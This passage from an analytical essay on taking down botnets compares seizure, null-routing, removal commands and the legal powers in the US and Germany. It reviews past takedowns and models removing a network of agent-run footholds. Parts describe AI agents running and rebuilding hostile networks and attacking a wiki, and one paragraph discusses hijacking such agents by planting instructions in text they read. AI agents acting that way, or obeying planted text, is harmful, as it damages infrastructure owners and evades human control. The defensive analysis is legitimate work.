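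They can also treat parts of the network differently. A water company could quietly remove the foothold in its own systems while investigators watched thousands of home routers. The controller might notice the loss, especially in a network whose footholds usually last for years. In a network like Raptor Train, which was constantly losing devices, a few more disappearances would not have stood out.

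Before cutting anything off, analysts need to take apart a captured implant to see how it responds to losing contact. It may look for another server, as Torpig's did, but it could be programmed to start an attack. Speed matters more if agents run the network. KV's operators took about two days to respond, while an agent that checked its compromised devices every few minutes could respond before investigators had finished their first round of removals.

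### The tools, and who may use them

The most direct method is to seize the command server. Police take the machine, or have the hosting company hand it over if it is rented, and the implants stop receiving orders. The server may also hold evidence. According to Peterson, the Kimwolf server contained source code, records of thousands of attacks and the addresses from which administrators had logged in. Lumen had noticed that server on its own network because other Kimwolf machines were contacting it. Seizing a server leaves the implants on the devices, where they will accept commands from a replacement if they can find one.

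Defenders can make a replacement server harder to find by blocking or redirecting the domain names that the implants look up. A carrier can also null-route a server's address, which means discarding all traffic to it. This takes effect almost immediately and needs no access to the infected devices, but it only affects traffic that crosses the carrier's network.

A removal command makes the implants delete themselves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* reports that the FBI deleted the KV malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked their contact with the machines controlling the botnet. The government first tested the procedure extensively on the Cisco and NetGear models involved. The block lasted only until the owner restarted the router, and the operators could then infect most of the routers again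 because they were too old to receive security fixes.

Owners therefore have to finish the removal. Police seldom know who owns an infected router, but an internet provider can match its IP address to a customer. The FBI asked providers to pass on its notice to owners of KV-infected routers it could not contact directly. An owner who receives such a notice still has to believe it and replace a router that seems to work well.

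Patching closes the flaw that let an intruder in, but it does not remove an intruder already inside. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. 字母榜 reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who maintains open-source software, saw somebody probing for a flaw about ten minutes after its fix became public. It is not known whether the probes involved AI. When Madhavapeddy gave an AI a rough hint about the flaw, it wrote attack code for a local test in under a minute.

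Fixing a service that many devices share can be faster than patching the devices. The Kimwolf botnet spread to devices behind home firewalls by abusing residential proxy networks. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) credits the security startup Synthient with helping to close the weakness that allowed this, and reports that researchers dramatically slowed the botnet's spread. The owners of the TV boxes did not have to do anything.

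Cutting off accounts and inference stops agents from planning and repairing, but leaves their implants in place.

Each tool needs a legal basis. The table compares the United States with Germany, which has had unusually direct powers over infected devices since 2021.

| Tool | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Seize servers | A court warrant, for servers in the country | A seizure order under the Code of Criminal Procedure |
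| Block or redirect names and traffic | A seizure warrant or civil injunction, usually served on the company that runs the domain ending | The federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, can order large internet providers to redirect traffic |
| Send a removal command | A remote-search warrant; since 2016, one judge can cover infected computers in many districts | BSI can order large providers to send clean-up commands for a named piece of malware, if they are able to |
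| Notify owners | No special power needed; after a remote search, officers must make reasonable efforts to notify owners | Providers must tell known customers when they learn that a customer's device is causing trouble |
| Patch | The government can order federal civilian agencies to patch, but not households | BSI can order regulated organisations to fix faults, but not households |
| Cut off accounts and inference | The provider's own terms; sanctions bar services to listed people | The provider's own terms; EU sanctions bar resources for listed people |

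In December 2024, BSI used its traffic-redirection power against BADBOX, malware that came preinstalled on cheap media players and picture frames. The order cut off up to 30,000 devices in Germany without anyone having to find their owners.

These powers mostly apply only within a country's own borders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* describes an operation against routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked in many countries, but the operation neutralised only those in the United States. Domain names are an exception, because an American company runs the .com ending. An American court can have a .com name redirected for infected devices everywhere, including in countries that would not let the FBI send those devices a command.

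### Five networks and what came back

Defenders have used these tools in different combinations, with mixed results. The starting points in the table differ because investigators rarely publish when they first learned of a network.

| Network | From discovery to action | Devices | Countries involved | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | About 3 months, from the worm's appearance in November 2008 to organised blocking in February 2009 | Up to 15 million infected, by some estimates; defenders blocked their orders but did not clean them | Domain registries in about 100 countries | It never went away: millions of computers were still infected in January 2011 |
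| GameOver Zeus | About 2 years 9 months, from its appearance in September 2011 to June 2014 | An estimated 500,000 to 1 million | The United States and more than 10 others | A smaller successor within six weeks |
| Emotet | About 2 years 5 months, from the start of the German investigation in August 2018 to January 2021 | More than 1.6 million infected in the ten months before the action | 8 | Rebuilt from November 2021 |
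| KV botnet | About 7 months, from the public warning about Volt Typhoon in May 2023 to December | Hundreds of American routers cleaned | The United States | The main part failed to recover; a sister network later regrew |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | About 3 months, from the discovery of Kimwolf's server to March 2026 | More than 3 million infected; the seizures did not clean them | The United States, Canada and Germany, with help from others | Kimwolf, probably within about three weeks |

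Conficker is the closest precedent for a very large network held in reserve. Schwartz (2011), in *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm*, reports an estimate of 15 million infected computers, yet the worm's author hardly used them. Like Torpig, Conficker generated a new list of domain names each day where it could look for orders. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that run domain endings formed the Conficker Working Group to block the names before the author could register them. Early versions of the worm generated 250 names a day. A March 2009 version generated 50,000 across about 110 domain endings, so the group needed help from registries all over the world.

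The same version could also pass data directly between infected computers. *Conficker Summary and Review*, by ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, records that another version became active in April on already infected computers. That version removed itself in May but left the direct connections in place.

The US Department of Homeland Security paid for a review of the effort, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the group thought its biggest success was keeping Conficker's author from gaining control of the botnet, and its biggest failure was the infected computers it could not clean. This slightly overstates the success, since somebody updated infected computers in April despite the blocking. The group had made the network much harder to use, but keeping it that way took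 continual work. ICANN (2010) describes a containment period of nearly a year, and Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reports that millions of machines were still infected when the review came out.

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had no central server that investigators could seize to stop it. Infected computers passed orders to one another, and if that failed, they tried 1,000 backup domain names a week. In June 2014, investigators blocked both routes at once. They took over the backup names and gave the infected computers false lists of machines to contact, which directed them to the investigators' own servers. Six weeks later, the US government reported that all or nearly all active infected computers were contacting only its substitute server. By then, owners and internet providers had removed the malware from 31% of the infected computers. The rest still carried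 it but could no longer receive the criminals' orders.

The alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, was in Russia, beyond the reach of American police, and has never been arrested. His botnet still failed to recover, so defenders can stop a botnet without an arrest if they take over every route its operators use to send it orders.

Emotet spread by email and sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over its servers from the inside, then used the botnet's update system to send a file that would uninstall Emotet on April 25. Emotet had also installed plenty of other malware, which the file did not remove. The 88-day delay gave organisations time to look for it. In November, the operators of TrickBot, another botnet, began installing a new version of Emotet on computers they controlled. By the following March, researchers had counted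 about 130,000 newly infected computers. The police had removed almost all of the original network, but enough of the people, code and business partners remained to build another.

The KV operators tried to rebuild at once. A backup server had started contacting infected devices on December 5, the day before the FBI's first warrant, so the operators may already have expected trouble. Black Lotus Labs found that they contacted 3,045 devices that month, 630 of them on more than one day, and calculated a reinfection rate of about 21%. Repeated contact is only a rough sign of reinfection, but it suggests that many devices were still open to the same attack. Lumen null-routed the known servers on December 12 and 13 and the backup servers on January 8. It saw no new command server for the rest of January.

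The FBI probably did not target JDY, the sister network that scanned for victims. JDY lost more than half its devices, apparently because its operators were busy elsewhere, but has since regained its former size. It used to consist entirely of two Cisco router models. Black Lotus Labs now finds devices from at least seven manufacturers in it and reports that its operators manage it through Tor. A removal designed for the original two models would now miss much of the network.

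On March 19, 2026, authorities acted against four botnets that were competing for the same devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* says American investigators seized domain names and virtual servers while police in Canada and Germany took action against the suspected operators. More than 20 companies and organisations helped, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. This was ten months after KrebsOnSecurity first reported a huge attack that appeared to be a test run for Aisuru.

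Peterson's affidavit reports that Kimwolf was operating again, with its commands travelling over Tor. The affidavit supported a charge that Alaska Native News dates to April 10, so the botnet had probably returned within about three weeks of the seizures. The new attacks were in the single digits of terabits per second, compared with a peak of about 30 before the seizures. The operator supposedly boasted of 36.6 million devices, but the drop in attack size is better evidence of the botnet's strength, and it suggests that the seizures did real damage.

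### What agents would change

In all five cases, infected devices received commands by a route that defenders could block or take over. This was their most useful common feature, because one action could affect devices whose owners nobody had identified. Operators have also worked hardest to change it. Kimwolf had already lost several command servers by December 2025 and come back stronger each time, according to Digital Watch's *New Kimwolf Android botnet linked to a record-breaking DDoS attacks*. In February, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Kimwolf's operators were testing anonymity networks as a backup. They may have learned from those early, partial disruptions what to protect before the larger one in March.

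A newer version of Kimwolf looks up its command server in a directory stored on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger copied across thousands of computers. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* points out that no company can be ordered to remove the entry. Unit 42 found that the malware reads the ledger through five public services and falls back on Tor if they all fail. Defenders could ask those services to refuse the lookup, but they would still have to deal with Tor. This version had been active since February, a month before the seizures.

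Agents could set up similar channels using existing techniques. Defenders would be in the weakest position against a network whose footholds each had orders in advance and did not need to contact anyone. However, the controller of such a network could not call off the attack, change the target or find out which footholds still worked.

A shared weakness would probably help defenders less against agents than it has in the past. The FBI could prepare one removal procedure for KV because most of the routers came from two manufacturers and carried the same malware. A hundred different implants would need a hundred procedures, each tested to ensure it would not disable a hospital's connection or a factory's controls. AI could help write and test these procedures, but defenders would need copies of the implants and the right equipment. Weaknesses in suppliers remain more promising. KrebsOnSecurity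 reports that in November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes that came with malware preinstalled. Experts expected this to cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other devices. It is too early to know whether the operators will recover.

Arresting an operator may not stop the network. Canadian police searched the suspected Kimwolf operator's home on the day of the seizures and arrested him in May on charges that included unauthorised use of a computer. He has since been extradited to the United States. By August, researchers were describing the new version but did not know whether the same group had written it. Malware can also remain in use for years after a takedown. *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* (U.S. Department of Justice) describes a January 2024 action that neutralised hundreds of routers that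 Russian military intelligence controlled through malware called Moobot. In August 2026, *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) reported a server that held Moobot's source code and records of current attacks.

If no one controls the agents, the nearest equivalent to an arrest would be cutting off their computing power. The attack on Hugging Face slowed when its coordinating agents stopped running, but a dormant network needs so little computing power that defenders may never find the machines.

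If agents could rebuild a network without orders, defenders would lose the pause they have usually had after a takedown. On the German wiki, administrators deleted about 100 of the agents' pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to 字母榜. Writing a page is far easier than breaking into a router, so the ratio is a poor guide to botnets, but it shows that manual clean-up can fall behind. Some botnets run by people already recover very quickly. IPIDEA, a residential proxy network, was back to nearly half its strength within hours of a disruption in January 2026 and later grew larger than before, with about 10 million addresses. CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow* quotes Lumen's researchers as concluding that action against a single such network will probably bring only brief relief, because these networks cooperate and can move millions of addresses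 to one another within hours.

### Proposals for disrupting agents

Most proposals for stopping hostile agents extend the existing tools to computing power. A cloud company that saw early signs of trouble could suspend an account's credentials or slow the processors it uses. With stronger evidence, the company could manually cut the power, cooling or network connection of a whole group of machines, in case the agents had learned to block a software shutdown. Companies already suspend accounts routinely. Using the physical measures against hostile agents is still only a proposal, and it would also disconnect any honest customers on the same machines.

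Defenders could also find command servers hidden behind Tor by running a large share of the volunteer machines that relay its traffic. One researcher estimated that this would cost about $80,000 a month for a 90% chance of locating a particular server within a month, which is cheap compared with the damage from a large botnet. But it would weaken the privacy of Tor's other users, including journalists and dissidents. A server that moved every week would also be harder to catch.

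Defenders could also plant text that leads the agents to stop, reveal information or follow new instructions. Researchers have hijacked agents this way in laboratories, but they often need hundreds or thousands of attempts, with feedback from the target, to find an instruction that works reliably. An agent on a real network may be gone after one attempt. Defenders have a better chance if they know which open-weight model the agent runs on, because they can practise on their own copy. They would still have to put the text where the agent will read it, and a confused agent with access to a power station might do something worse than it had planned.

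Decoys have had more encouraging results. In one experiment, attacking agents spent about 90% of their commands on decoy resources. That would slow a network's growth and give defenders time, but it would not remove existing footholds.

The most ambitious proposals are the least tested. One would send defensive agents to find hostile ones and disable them wherever they ran. Those agents would have to break into strangers' computers in many countries, which few of the legal powers described above would allow, and a mistake could spread as fast as the original attack. Another would ask the largest internet carriers to disconnect large parts of the internet temporarily. A dormant implant would still be on its router when the connection came back, and the shutdown would have caused hospitals and banks much of the harm it was meant to prevent.

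### A rough timetable for 10,000 footholds

Suppose defenders discover a network of 10,000 varied footholds in 50 countries. The speeds of past operations give a rough idea of how long removal would take, under these assumptions:

1. Each country has 200 footholds. There are 100 kinds of implant, each on 100 devices.
2. Ten teams each need a week to analyse one kind and test a way to remove it, so all 100 kinds take ten weeks. This is a guess, and probably an optimistic one. By then, defenders have found 80% of the footholds in every country.
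3. Half the countries are ready to act in week 15. That is about the longest that the March 2026 action could have taken after the discovery of Kimwolf's server, and it involved only three main countries. Another 15 countries are ready after a year, roughly as long as the effort to contain Conficker. The last ten never act.
4. A removal command works on half of the known footholds. The owners of the rest receive a notice and clean up at the pace seen after the GameOver Zeus takedown, when 31% of infections disappeared in six weeks, or about 6% of the remainder each week.
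5. The network neither attacks nor replaces its losses.

| Weeks after discovery | What has happened | Footholds left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Analysis is complete and 8,000 footholds are known | 10,000 |
| 15 | 25 countries have sent removal commands | 8,000 |
| Just before 52 | Owners in those countries have had 37 weeks to respond | 6,200 |
| 52 | 15 more countries have sent removal commands | 5,000 |
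| 89 | Owners in the second group have also had 37 weeks | 3,700 |

After a year, half the network, or 3,700 footholds, would remain. Defenders would never have found 2,000 of them, and 1,600 would be in the ten countries that did not act.

The last assumption is the least realistic. At the 3% weekly risk used earlier, there is a 37% chance that the network attacks before the first removals in week 15. If it hasn't attacked by then, those removals alert its controller while 8,000 footholds still work. KV's operators reacted in about two days. In this timetable, owners remove only about 30 footholds in that time.

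Rebuilding would also undo much of the defenders' work. Black Lotus Labs calculated a 21% reinfection rate for KV. If this network regained the same share of the devices it lost, it would have about 6,000 footholds after a year instead of 5,000. Between weeks 15 and 52, defenders remove an average of 135 footholds a week. Agents could offset those removals by gaining one new foothold every 75 minutes. Palisade's chain of agents was faster than that, though against easy targets.

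Better preparation would help, but only partly. If 40 countries had agreed on the legal steps in advance and could act together in week 10, 6,800 footholds would remain after the first day and about 3,800 after a year. Most of those would still be undiscovered or in countries where defenders could not act.

A shared command channel would change the result far more. If all 10,000 implants depended on one channel and had no fallback, defenders who took it over in week 15 would cut off every foothold that day, including the 2,000 they had not found and those in the ten countries that refused to help. Owners could then clean up their devices over several months, as they did with GameOver Zeus. The teams should start by looking for whatever the footholds share, and catalogue the hundred implants only as far as that search requires.

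If they find no shared channel, they are unlikely to remove the network in time. They would do better to spend the 15 weeks protecting its probable targets by removing the footholds at power and water companies first, cancelling passwords there, and making sure staff can run the pumps by hand.
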